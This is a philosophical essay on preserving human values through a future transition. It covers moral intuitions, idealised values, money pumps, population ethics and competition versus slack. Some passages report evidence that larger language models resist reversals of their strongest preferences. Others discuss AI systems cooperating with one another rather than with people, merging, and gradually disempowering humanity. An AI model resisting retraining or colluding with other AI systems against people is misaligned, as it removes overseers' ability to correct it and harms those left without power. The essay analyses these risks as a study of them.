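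In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated a different trolley experiment with more than 27,000 people in over 45 countries. Karl Landsteiner Private University's *Moral dilemma is solved similarly worldwide* (2022) describes the responses as similar around the world. Awad and colleagues think the shared ordering probably comes from basic features of human thinking, but a later study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, objects that they gave no evidence for this.

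Even if people widely share these moral intuitions, their agreement may not count for much. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all inherited the same inclination, the other hundred add no evidence, and the chance is still 60%. So the agreement shows that future decision-makers could find these intuitions almost anywhere, but not that the intuitions are correct.

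### Keeping verdicts, people or a capacity

The easiest way to preserve intuitions is to record them. The delegates could ask millions of people about thousands of cases, varying the order and wording to show where their answers conflict. But no one could infer from answers about boxcars what those people would have thought about merging two minds. Successors who no longer share the reactions may read the record the way people today read a list of ancient taboos.

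People who still have the intuitions can answer new questions. But their intuitions will change without anyone deciding that they should. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people have become more willing over recent decades to accept sacrifices like the one in Footbridge, with about 45 to 60% of those born after 1990 accepting them. The delegates could try to prevent such changes by training children to give the old answers, but those answers would then be useless as evidence about value because the training would have produced them.

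The delegates could instead keep the capacity to form intuitions, which includes being disturbed by a case, noticing that the reaction conflicts with one's principles, and sometimes changing one's mind. An Athenian with this capacity could come to see that slavery was wrong. But the capacity does not guarantee any particular verdict, and people who have it may come to approve of things that everyone now abhors.

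A realist should care most about preserving the capacity for moral intuition, because later people could use it to learn things about value that records of present intuitions leave out. Records would still be useful for checking whether the capacity had deteriorated. A constructivist has more reason to preserve the attitudes of particular people, because different attitudes might make different things valuable. An expressivist delegate who hates cruelty will want later people to hate it too, so preserving a capacity that might lead them to enjoy it is not enough.

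### The same person, different destinations

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives reasons to doubt that there is a single answer to where reflection would take people's present values. This is a difficulty for the idea that the delegates could store everyone's present values and let an AI work out that answer. The essay examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view makes good sense of ordinary mistakes, such as that of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy but would stop worrying about it if he learned that it was an unfeeling robot.

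It is much less clear which idealised version should count. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than any human's, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his present self with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something present Joe cannot understand and that are probably not conscious. Present Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe considers that a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or his values may have become alien despite his human past.

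The problem also arises on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think it improved their understanding, while an altruist who hears about it may think it is a kind of brainwashing. Even two versions of the same person who read all the same books might end up with different values if they read them in a different order.

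Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right procedure for idealising a person's values. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, but the facts alone do not settle how much weight to give simplicity or empathy. The second is to use the procedure the person now favours, but people are often torn about how to reflect, and they may favour a bad one. The third is to ask the idealised person which procedure was right. This is circular and too easy to satisfy, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

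Different ways of reflecting on one's values may still lead to similar conclusions, or at least rule out some of the same things. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many plausible versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. But where the conclusions differ, he thinks people have to choose what to value and cannot simply discover it. A realist will say that one way of reflecting leads to the truth, but people may have no way of telling in advance which one it is.

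Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect within a few minutes. Reading Push before Switch nearly doubled the share of people who judged the two cases alike. The experiment can't show whether years of reflection would remove the difference or increase it. The delegates could find out more by having several groups reflect separately, in different orders, while other people keep the values everyone started with. If the groups agreed, their conclusions would depend less on the order in which they happened to reflect. If they disagreed, the people who kept the original values could still compare the results with what they cared about at the beginning.

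### The case for leaving them behind

Peter Singer has long argued that reactions to cases like Push are left over from life in small groups, where violence meant attacking someone at close quarters, and that they should not override reasoning about everyone's welfare. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings give this some support. People rated Push at 5.3 and Drop at 4.5, although both involve using a person's death to save others. Yet when asked directly, about six in ten of the philosophers said that harming someone personally was neither better nor worse. If physical contact doesn't matter, many people are responding to something irrelevant when they judge these cases.

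Present intuitions may be even less reliable about the decisions that a transition will bring. Our ancestors never had to deal with minds that can copy themselves, or with populations of trillions. People also find it easy to ignore the suffering of a fish, and a constitution based on such intuitions could prolong a great deal of suffering. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the way ethicists use thought experiments, but notes that sceptics such as Edouard Machery see deep problems in it.

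Some people add that deferring to later reflection carries no risk. If all good ways of reflecting reach the same conclusion, people who hold on to their present intuitions will miss it, and if the conclusions differ, nothing is lost by picking one way of reflecting. One reader of Carlsmith's essay answered that this holds only for people who are very unsure what they value, because someone with firm convictions may give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a procedure's arbitrary result.

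Singer's argument is persuasive about Push, and probably about many other reactions. But it relies on the judgements that suffering is bad and that it matters equally whoever suffers, and critics can ask where those came from too, so it is an argument for trusting some intuitions over others. It gives the delegates good reason to let the AI overrule a reaction that nobody can defend, but much less reason to eliminate the reaction. If they overrule the reluctance to replace the ten beings and later regret it, people who still feel that reluctance can help explain what went wrong. That help would be lost if the delegates had bred the reluctance out, because their successors would know only that people used to mind.

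## Does making values consistent preserve them?

Delegates who keep present moral judgements will keep some that contradict one another. An AI that has to act on those judgements for a million years will run into the conflicts, so the delegates may want to remove them first. But "consistent" has three meanings, and values can be consistent in one sense but not in the others.

Suppose a woman thinks that nobody should eat dogs but sees nothing wrong with eating pigs. She also believes that pigs are as intelligent as dogs and that equally intelligent animals deserve equal treatment. Her judgements contradict one another, but they are stable if she never changes them. If she gives up pork because of what she already believed about dogs, her values are no longer stable, but the new ones are continuous with the old because they grew out of them. If someone instead gives her a drug that makes her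 stop caring about animals, her values become free of contradiction and perhaps permanently stable, but they are not continuous with what she cared about before.

People have reasons to want their values to be consistent and stable. Someone whose judgements contradict one another can't act on all of them, and someone whose values keep changing can't carry out a long plan. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) add in *Incoherent Values?* that it is hard to trust someone whose choice in one situation gives no clue to their choice in a similar one. They also note that a person whose values change radically has in some sense become a different person, which is a reason to care about continuity.

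### Three plans for a planet

Suppose the delegates have three plans for a planet and measure welfare on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad and 100 is a superb life.

- Plan A: 100 million people, all at 3.
- Plan B: one million people at 101 and another 99 million at 1.
- Plan C: the same one million people at 100, and nobody else.

They prefer A to B, because everyone in A is equally well off and average welfare is 3 instead of 2. They prefer B to C, because everyone in C would be better off in B, and the extra people in B have lives worth living. But they prefer C to A, because C's million superb lives seem better than A's many lives barely worth living. Each judgement is plausible, but the three together are circular.

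A contractor could make money from this. The delegates have already chosen A, and the contractor charges 1 for each change of plan. They pay to change from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A. They now have the plan they started with and are 3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a new professor in 1955 pays a dean $20 three times to move between posts that trade prestige against salary, and ends up with the original contract.

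Delegates who plan ahead can escape this version. They can see that if they held B, they would pay to go back to A, so changing from C to B would mean paying to end up with A. They prefer C to that, so they pay 1 for C and stop.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a money pump that works even on people who plan ahead. The contractor announces three offers in advance, and the dealing ends as soon as the delegates accept one. The first offer is to pay 1 and keep A. The second is to switch from A to B, and the third is to switch from A to C, both for free. If the delegates refuse all three, they keep A and pay nothing.

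They reason backwards from the third offer, which they would accept because they prefer C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less 1. They choose A less 1, so they pay 1 for a plan they already had. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost someone more than a million dollars.

The delegates could refuse any change that would take them back to the option they started with. If they begin with A, they change to C and then to B, and then turn down the change back to A. No contractor can exploit them further, but they are left with B although they prefer A. The same policy would leave them with C if they had begun with B, and with A if they had begun with C, so what happens to the planet would depend on which option they happened to start with. Gustafsson also argues that sticking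 to a plan in this way has problems of its own.

Another reply is that being easy to exploit does not show that someone's values are wrong. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, questions whether it even proves them irrational. Parents who would pay any ransom for a child are easy to exploit, and nobody thinks they should love the child less. I find this reply convincing, though limited.

The parents at least get their child back, though, while the delegates pay and get nothing in return. Moral realists also have an objection to the circle that doesn't depend on the contractor. If "better than" works like "taller than", the three judgements cannot all be true. But neither objection shows which judgement the delegates should give up.

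### Every repair has a different winner

The delegates can remove the contradiction by reversing any one of the three judgements.

| Judgement reversed | New ranking | What the delegates now accept |
|---|---|---|
| C is better than A | A, B, C | A large crowd of barely good lives can be better than a million superb ones |
| A is better than B | B, C, A | An unequal world can be better than an equal one with higher average welfare |
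| B is better than C | C, A, B | It can be worse to benefit everyone and add people whose lives are worth living |

Each repair keeps two of the three original judgements and puts a different plan first. An AI told only to make the delegates' values consistent could therefore choose any of the three plans and still follow its instructions. The delegates could tell it to reverse the judgement they hold least firmly, but they will disagree about which one that is, and their answers may depend on the order in which they consider the plans.

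The delegates could also decline to rank some of the plans. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person still has no preference after a dollar is added to the egg, they have a gap in their preferences rather than being indifferent. The delegates could keep preferring A to B and suspend judgement about how C compares with either. This would rule out only B, but it would suspend two judgements, whereas a repair would reverse one.

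Such gaps bear on the argument that people best serve whatever they care about by giving it consistent numerical values, which Grace (2021) reconstructs in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems prove this, because anyone who does otherwise is open to exploitation. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. People with gaps can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they know in advance what offers are coming and their other preferences do not go in circles, this policy never makes them act against a preference. So the delegates can avoid exploitation without ranking everything.

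### When plausible judgements cannot all be kept

It is tempting to think that a better theory of population ethics would make the difficulty go away. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that no theory which ranks populations by welfare alone can satisfy three reasonable conditions without having at least one of three unwelcome implications. The conditions are:

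- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- Adding enough people with superb lives, plus one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

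The unwelcome implications are:

- For any population with superb lives, some population with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.
- Adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.
- A perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

Arrhenius later proved further theorems from other conditions. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius* lists six in a table, all of which use a version of the first condition above. That condition is very hard to doubt, so people who want to avoid the theorems' conclusions usually question other assumptions.

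One escape is to say that no number of barely good lives can add up to a superb one. Thornley argues in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* that this fails once the theory also has to rank risky choices, as any usable theory must. The economist Dean Spears responded that a satisfactory theory is possible if people stop requiring it to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and Thornley agreed that a theory that implies the conclusion could still be satisfactory. They may be right, but anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent would have to give up a value to accept it.

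The delegates can sometimes act before choosing a repair. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* points out that conflicting theories may all favour the same climate policy. If every repair ranks some fourth plan last, the delegates can reject that plan today and leave the conflict among the other three to their successors.

### Stable values and continuous values

A forest that takes ten generations to mature will do so only if all ten want it. If each generation keeps its parents' values with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Raising the probability to 0.99 increases the chance to about 90%. But the belief that slavery is acceptable would also become more likely to last, by the same amount.

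Whether the delegates should want more stability therefore depends on how likely they are to be right and on what is at stake. Suppose they think their values have a 60% chance of being right, and that making them last would do 10 units of good if they are right and 20 units of harm if they are wrong. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so they should leave their values open to change, even though they are probably right. It would be better still to make the values hard to lose by accident but let people revise them for good reasons. Requiring two successive generations to agree to a change would partly achieve this, since it would stop a passing fashion but allow a lasting change of mind.

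Continuity allows such revisions, but changing values in small steps does not guarantee it. Gustafsson describes someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, but can easily tell one from three. Values could drift in the same way, so that each generation finds its own change negligible but the first would be horrified by the last. The woman who gives up pork makes a large change at once, but it is continuous because she can explain it by something she already cared about. So a better test is whether people could justify a change to those who held the earlier values. Even this test fails for a descendant like galaxy Joe, whose reasons nobody today could follow.

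### Do AI systems have consistent preferences?

If AI systems are among the future decision-makers, it matters whether they have consistent values of their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair in both orders and asked repeatedly. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers, using this formula for the probability that a model chooses x over y:

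P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle like the delegates'. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

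Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this was partly an effect of forcing the model to choose. When they let GPT-4o answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison between countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could give a neutral answer about their preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They found that models sometimes express indifference by always choosing "A" or always choosing "B". Averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into an even split, but it does not help if a faint association with a country's name determines an indifferent model's choice. The resulting ranking could be perfectly consistent without showing that the model cares about anything.

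Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences extended to new cases. They took 100 of the statements, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers something to a kayak should also prefer an improved version of that thing to a kayak. On average, the models' choices followed the right order from the weakest version to the strongest in only 59.5% of cases, although the same models picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time when the two were shown side by side. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the choices moved in the right direction overall.

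Larger models did no better in this test. Reasoning before answering raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25% to 58% but lowered one other model's score. Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be accurately reproducing contradictions in what people write about these subjects. If so, a developer who trains the contradictions out of a model is deciding how to resolve them on behalf of everyone who disagrees about these subjects.

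Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found rankings in seven models that predicted about 94% of their remaining choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges preferred entries written for outcomes the model ranked highly in 51.2% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting entries in 76.8% of cases. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that preferences fitted to models' answers do not fully match their choices in games, especially about their own payoffs.

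The newest results are more favourable to the models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) put 175 questions to each model 20 times. The questions were clear and either had high stakes or had an obvious good answer, so neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain contradictory replies. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had retrained on narrow material did much worse. One of them, trained on facts that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to bring up Hitler when asked who the user was as when asked who it was. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim it shows that the leading models are coherent.

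Current models rarely contradict themselves on clear and important questions, but their preferences among less familiar options are much less consistent. Models also have trouble representing other people's values consistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to quantify what a person would want in flights, apartments and hotels, and no single set of utilities could reproduce the answers. Delegates who ask an AI to work out what humanity wants could therefore get a contradictory account even of people whose wishes are consistent.

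Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This does not show that the models would resist retraining, but if more capable systems did, the stability of their values would be dangerous wherever those values were wrong.

### Caring about less

Consistency seems unlikely to be good in itself. The easiest way to become consistent is to care about fewer things. A mind that wants only paperclips never has to weigh equality against happiness, and no contractor can lead it through a series of choices that ends where it began. If consistency were good in itself, the delegates would have some reason to admire this mind and to simplify their own values to resemble its values.

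Consistency indicates careful thought only when thinking produced it. The woman who gives up pork and the woman who takes the drug are equally consistent, so the delegates would have to know how each of them became so. Contradictions don't always indicate carelessness either, since philosophers who have thought about population ethics for decades still feel drawn to judgements they know are incompatible.

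Consistency is also an enabler, because people who act on contradictory judgements undo their own work. But this is a reason to make decisions consistent, which the delegates can do without changing anyone's values. They can settle the planet under plan A and still teach their children why many of them preferred plan C.

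## Do our values depend on slack?

People can hold a perfectly consistent set of values and still lose one of them because it is expensive. Suppose two equal groups of settlers share a new planet. One group goes on feeding its horses when they are too old to work, and the cost makes it grow 1% less than the other group in each generation. Nobody attacks anyone, and all the children keep their parents' customs. After t generations, the horse-keepers' share of the population is:

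share = 0.99ᵗ / (1 + 0.99ᵗ)

The same calculation works for cheaper customs.

| Cost per generation | Share after 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 48% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 48% | 27% |

If keeping horses carries a 1% disadvantage, a population of a million contains about 43 horse-keepers after 1,000 generations. The custom has almost vanished, although nobody decided against it. A thousand generations take humans about 25,000 years, but a program that copied itself once a day would take less than three years.

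Persuasion can stop the decline. If one in a thousand of the rivals' children took up the custom in each generation, and nobody gave it up, the horse-keepers' share would settle at 10%. Slack can stop it too. If food is so plentiful that everyone has as many children as they want, keeping horses doesn't reduce the group's numbers. Once food limits the population, feeding horses means fewer people. Under strong enough competition, whatever does not help its owners survive and multiply tends to disappear.

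### The dream time

In a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, Bostrom applied this reasoning to much of what people enjoy, including humour, art and idle conversation. He thought that preventing their loss would take a single power at the top of the world order that could control evolution.

In *This is the Dream Time*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the present is a brief exception. Wealth per person has been rising only because income has grown faster than population, which cannot continue. Even if income only doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Groups that have many children, such as the Hutterites, will also outgrow the rest. Unless strong central control prevents it, most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, though Hanson expects them to be basically happy. They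 will remember our era as a "dreamtime" when rich people could act on false beliefs and on values that didn't help them survive, because their wealth protected them from the consequences.

A reader replied that whoever is in charge may restrict reproduction where it causes trouble, so crowded regions could exist beside others whose inhabitants don't want to multiply. That is possible only if something stops the crowded regions from taking over the rest, and a Choice Transition would provide that sort of steering.

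Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson thought the delusions had been a distraction. In the original essay, he had noticed that selection was weaker, but had not considered how culture would keep changing while selection stayed weak, or how painful a return to strong selection might be. Throughout, he judges behaviour by whether it is adaptive, which is different from whether it is good, since feeding an old horse may be maladaptive without being a mistake.

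In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) extended the argument to any competition in which people can get ahead by sacrificing something else they care about. In one example, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes their customers, who don't know about it, ill. Growers who use it undercut those who refuse, until every remaining grower uses it. None of them then has an advantage over the others, and the customers are still ill. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain this kind of competition, but Alexander expects technology to weaken all three.

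*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that this view is too pessimistic because it treats people as entirely selfish, and niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. Whether it would win depends on what they do with the other 5%. A grower who just refuses to use the pesticide goes bankrupt. If each grower instead pays a little towards an inspector who fines anyone using it, refusing no longer puts a grower at a disadvantage.

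### Did competition make people kind?

Hanson and Alexander both treat many good things as luxuries that competition takes away. Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025 that competition produced human values. Humans evolved under fierce competition, like every other species, so he concluded that competition cannot destroy everything people care about.

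The main reason is that cooperation is a very good way to compete. A group that works together can beat the same number of individuals who fight alone. But a group lasts only if it can deal with cheats, and Millidge thinks much of human morality exists for this purpose. Friends help each other through bad times. Anger makes people punish those who break agreements, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore everybody else. Curiosity and play are ways of exploring. Many animals have similar drives, but human societies have turned theirs into ideals such as duty and justice, and later into liberalism, which lets people work together even when they disagree.

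Slack plays no role in this account. Millidge says that a population drifts when selection pressure eases, and that drift mostly produces strange things nobody values, because most changes to a good design make it worse.

Kindness can spread without slack if it adds more to a group's growth than it takes away. Suppose kindness between neighbours slows a group's growth by 1% per generation but adds 2% through cooperation. The kind group then gains about 1% per generation on its rival. If the two groups start at equal size, the kind group will make up 73% of the population after 100 generations.

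But the old horses will never repay anyone. Perhaps people feed them because selection made humans sympathetic towards children and friends, and the feeling extends to other creatures. Evolution cannot easily remove the sympathy for horses and leave the rest, so a wasteful kindness may survive alongside a useful one for a long time. A company designing an AI system might be able to remove the wasteful kindness quickly and keep the useful one. Millidge's argument is therefore convincing about kindness towards those who can return it, but much weaker when they cannot.

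Commenters on the talk raised related objections. One argued that competition rewards people for acting like friends, whether or not they care about each other for their own sake. A clever enough agent can act like a friend without caring, then betray its allies when circumstances change. Another commenter said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third doubted that slack, competition or any other natural force reliably produces goodness. Someone replied accepting most of this, and claimed only that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution.

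### Would AI systems meet the conditions?

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to emerge everywhere. The talk lists six conditions and considers how AI systems might fail to meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from working together | Trade is better than fighting | Systems that each want only one thing have less to trade |
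| A need to prevent cheating | Much of morality deals with cheats | Systems might read one another's thoughts, so that nobody could cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | Systems would probably remember better than people do |
| Good communication | Allies can make agreements | Systems could pass the contents of their minds to one another directly |
| Limited computation | Agents need simple rules, such as not stealing | Systems might calculate in each case whether stealing pays |

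The conditions about memory and power work together, as a simple game shows. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. After every deal there is a 90% chance of another, and a trader who has been cheated will cheat in every later deal. Traders who both stay honest gain 30 each on average. A trader who cheats an honest partner from the start gains 14 on average, 5 from the first deal and 9 from later ones. If the traders will never meet again, cheating an honest partner brings 5 instead of 3.

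Now suppose that one trader is so weak that it has to deal honestly whatever happens. The stronger one can cheat every time, which is worth 50. A good memory does not help the weaker trader, because it can't do anything about the thefts it remembers.

Millidge notes that there is a large gap between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all rivals combined. Ten systems of strength 1 can together restrain one of strength 5. But they have a reason to include humans in the coalition only if humans make it stronger. People have mostly cooperated with other people of similar power, and one commenter finds humans' treatment of other species a discouraging precedent.

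The limit on computation may also stop mattering sooner than the talk suggests. Millidge thinks that people follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" because working out the consequences each time would take too long, and that only a very capable AI could do without them. The commenter who distinguished real friendship from useful friendship replied that ordinary people revise useful habits all the time. Someone who has walked the same way for decades, for example, changes their gait as soon as they put on high heels. An AI that cooperated only out of habit would not need to be exceptionally capable to notice when the habit was no longer useful.

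AI systems could be much better than people at cooperating with one another. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer more land had to trust a general, who might seize the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Systems might also merge and pursue their combined goals. Millidge thinks this could produce enormous minds made up of many smaller ones, and accepts that a single power might eventually control everything, which would end the competition that was supposed to keep values decent.

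Millidge advises making as many AI systems as possible share values that people can live with, so that they outnumber and restrain the bad ones. Millidge also advises connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part. The first recommendation is sensible whatever one thinks of the rest. The expectation that AI systems will cooperate with one another also seems well founded, but it doesn't follow that they will cooperate with people or care about anyone.

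### Does slack help people find something better?

Slack may also let people or animals try things that bring no benefit at first. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Scott Alexander imagines a planet of blind animals that could evolve eyes in three steps. Each step adds a part that makes an animal need 1% more food, and no part is useful without the others. Under perfect competition, a lineage with the first part always dies out before it can evolve the second. If disasters often kill most of the animals, the survivors have plenty of room for a while, and some lineages with partial eyes may last long enough to evolve the rest. With no competition at all, eyes would appear now and then but never spread, so the animals need a balance of slack and competition.

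A commenter objected that real evolution can go in hundreds of thousands of directions, not one. Animals wandering at random would never assemble an eye, however much slack they had, because they could assemble far too many other things instead. On Earth, it helped that each part of an eye was slightly useful, which guided evolution in the right direction. This is a good objection to the idea that slack is enough, and it agrees with what Millidge says about drift. Slack may still help a search that already has some guidance.

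Experiments on bacteria give some support for that. Nahum and colleagues (2015) compared freely mixing populations of *E. coli* with populations split into patches that exchanged few migrants. A successful mutant spreads slowly between patches, so different adaptations can evolve in different patches before one takes over. The mixed populations adapted faster at first, but the divided ones eventually became fitter.

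Selection is also weaker in small populations, where luck often outweighs a slight disadvantage. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* describes an experiment with 24 small populations of *E. coli* and 6 that were about 50 times as large. They evolved for 500 generations in either a simple sugar solution or a richer broth. In both, the small populations came to differ significantly from one another in fitness, as one would expect if they had explored more widely.

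However, wider exploration does not always help. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* calculates how well populations of different sizes would do early in adaptation, using eight sets of measurements of how combinations of mutations affect fitness. Larger populations generally did better, and an intermediate size had a clear advantage in only two of the eight sets.

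Research on companies is similarly mixed. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations, defining slack as resources beyond the minimum needed for a given output. They propose that innovation is highest with a moderate amount of slack, because spare resources let people experiment more but also weaken discipline over their projects. In *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), they concluded that managers should look for the best amount instead of asking whether slack is good or bad. But *Organizational slack*, which covers 529 high-tech companies in Taiwan from 1997 to 2005, found that companies with moderate slack performed worst. Both results could be right, since innovation and performance are different.

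All of these results concern success at something competition already rewards. Once an animal has a complete eye, selection will spread it. A moral discovery may not spread this way. If people in a protected valley correctly concluded that old horses deserve care, acting on that belief would still put them at a 1% disadvantage per generation after they left the valley. A society may therefore need slack both to make a moral discovery and to keep acting on it.

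### Leisure, spare resources and protection from rivals

This sense of "slack" comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defined it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *Another Look at 'Slack'* defends the definition and explains how slack differs from freedom. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but it does not bind the rich, who have houses. People can escape a constraint if someone removes it, they have enough in reserve not to care, or they find a way round it.

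Removing a constraint can even leave people with less slack. Suppose a town repeals its ban on Sunday trading. Shopkeepers are now free to open on Sundays, but customers go to whoever is open, so within a year every shopkeeper has to open and give up their day off.

The delegates therefore need to know which kind of slack they want to keep. A farmer whose machines do all the work has leisure, but may still lose the farm to a larger rival. A farmer with five years of savings has spare resources, enough to hold off that rival for about that long. If the law forbids anyone to buy the farm or drive its owner out of business, the farmer is protected from rivals but may still work from dawn to dusk.

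A value that puts people at a competitive disadvantage needs protection from competitors more than it needs leisure or spare resources. Leisure gives people time to think about what they care about, but it doesn't stop competitors from using the same time to grow. Spare resources delay the pressure from those competitors. Leaving some of space unsettled would preserve a very large reserve for future decision-makers, but only if it were protected from anyone who might rush out and claim it.

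Individuals can rarely provide that protection for themselves. Alexander gives the example of a planet where, once in an eon, a solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Animals with shields need 1% more food, so between flares the others outcompete them until almost no shielded animals are left. Any animal that kept its shield out of foresight would only have disappeared before the flare. Some features of the present may likewise be useless for thousands of years and then become indispensable.

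A larger body can use rules to solve the problem if it has to compete with other such bodies. A researcher who spends ten years on a difficult idea will lose a yearly contest to colleagues who publish trivial papers. A university can offer tenure, and if this leads to better work, it should do better than universities that do not. Post-war Japan used tariffs to protect its car makers while they learned. Alexander adds that American tariffs had to be low enough for the improved cars to compete in the United States, so that the better methods could spread.

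This kind of protection lasts only as long as it helps the larger body to win. It would protect tenure, but perhaps not the horses. If a transition leaves one coalition without rivals, the larger body may face no competition, and its rules will then depend on what its rulers want. Rules can also reward the wrong thing. Scientists once tried to breed insects that limited their own numbers. They killed off any group that grew too large, and the insects evolved to eat one another's young.

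### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, but also because they depend on people to function. A government that depends on workers to pay taxes and on soldiers to obey orders has to keep enough of them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems can do the work, fight the wars and write the songs, institutions will no longer have that reason to serve people.

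This can happen without anyone intending it. Each company that replaces its staff may be doing what its customers and shareholders want, and any company that holds back will lose business to the others. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. The losses reinforce one another, because people who earn less have less political influence, and people with less influence are less able to defend their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

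Societies already support many people who contribute nothing to the economy, for example by paying pensions, and few would call this a competitive strategy. But most voters expect to be old one day, and the state still needs the work of pensioners' children, so it is hard to know how much support would remain if nobody's work mattered. Ownership might protect people for longer, since a human who owns shares in an automated company can live on the dividends, but only if courts and police keep enforcing the claims of owners who are no longer useful to them.

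People in this situation might have more leisure than anyone in history and, at first, more wealth, but they would lack protection from rivals. A country that kept supporting them would be like the settlers who fed their old horses.

The horse-keepers dwindle because they feed their old horses and their rivals do not. If both groups had to do so, both would grow a little more slowly and neither would outgrow the other. The delegates could likewise require every government and large company to support people and to obtain human consent for its main decisions, however much this slowed them down. The rule would have to cover everyone able to compete, including settlers in distant star systems, because a single exempt group growing 1% faster would have nearly everything after 1,000 generations.

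## What does diversity protect, and what does it cost?

A rule that binds every government and company makes them alike in one respect, and a coalition that has written one such rule will find reasons to write more. It might argue that if everyone has to support people, everyone should also have the same courts, schools and AI advisers. Any mistake the delegates made could then be repeated everywhere.

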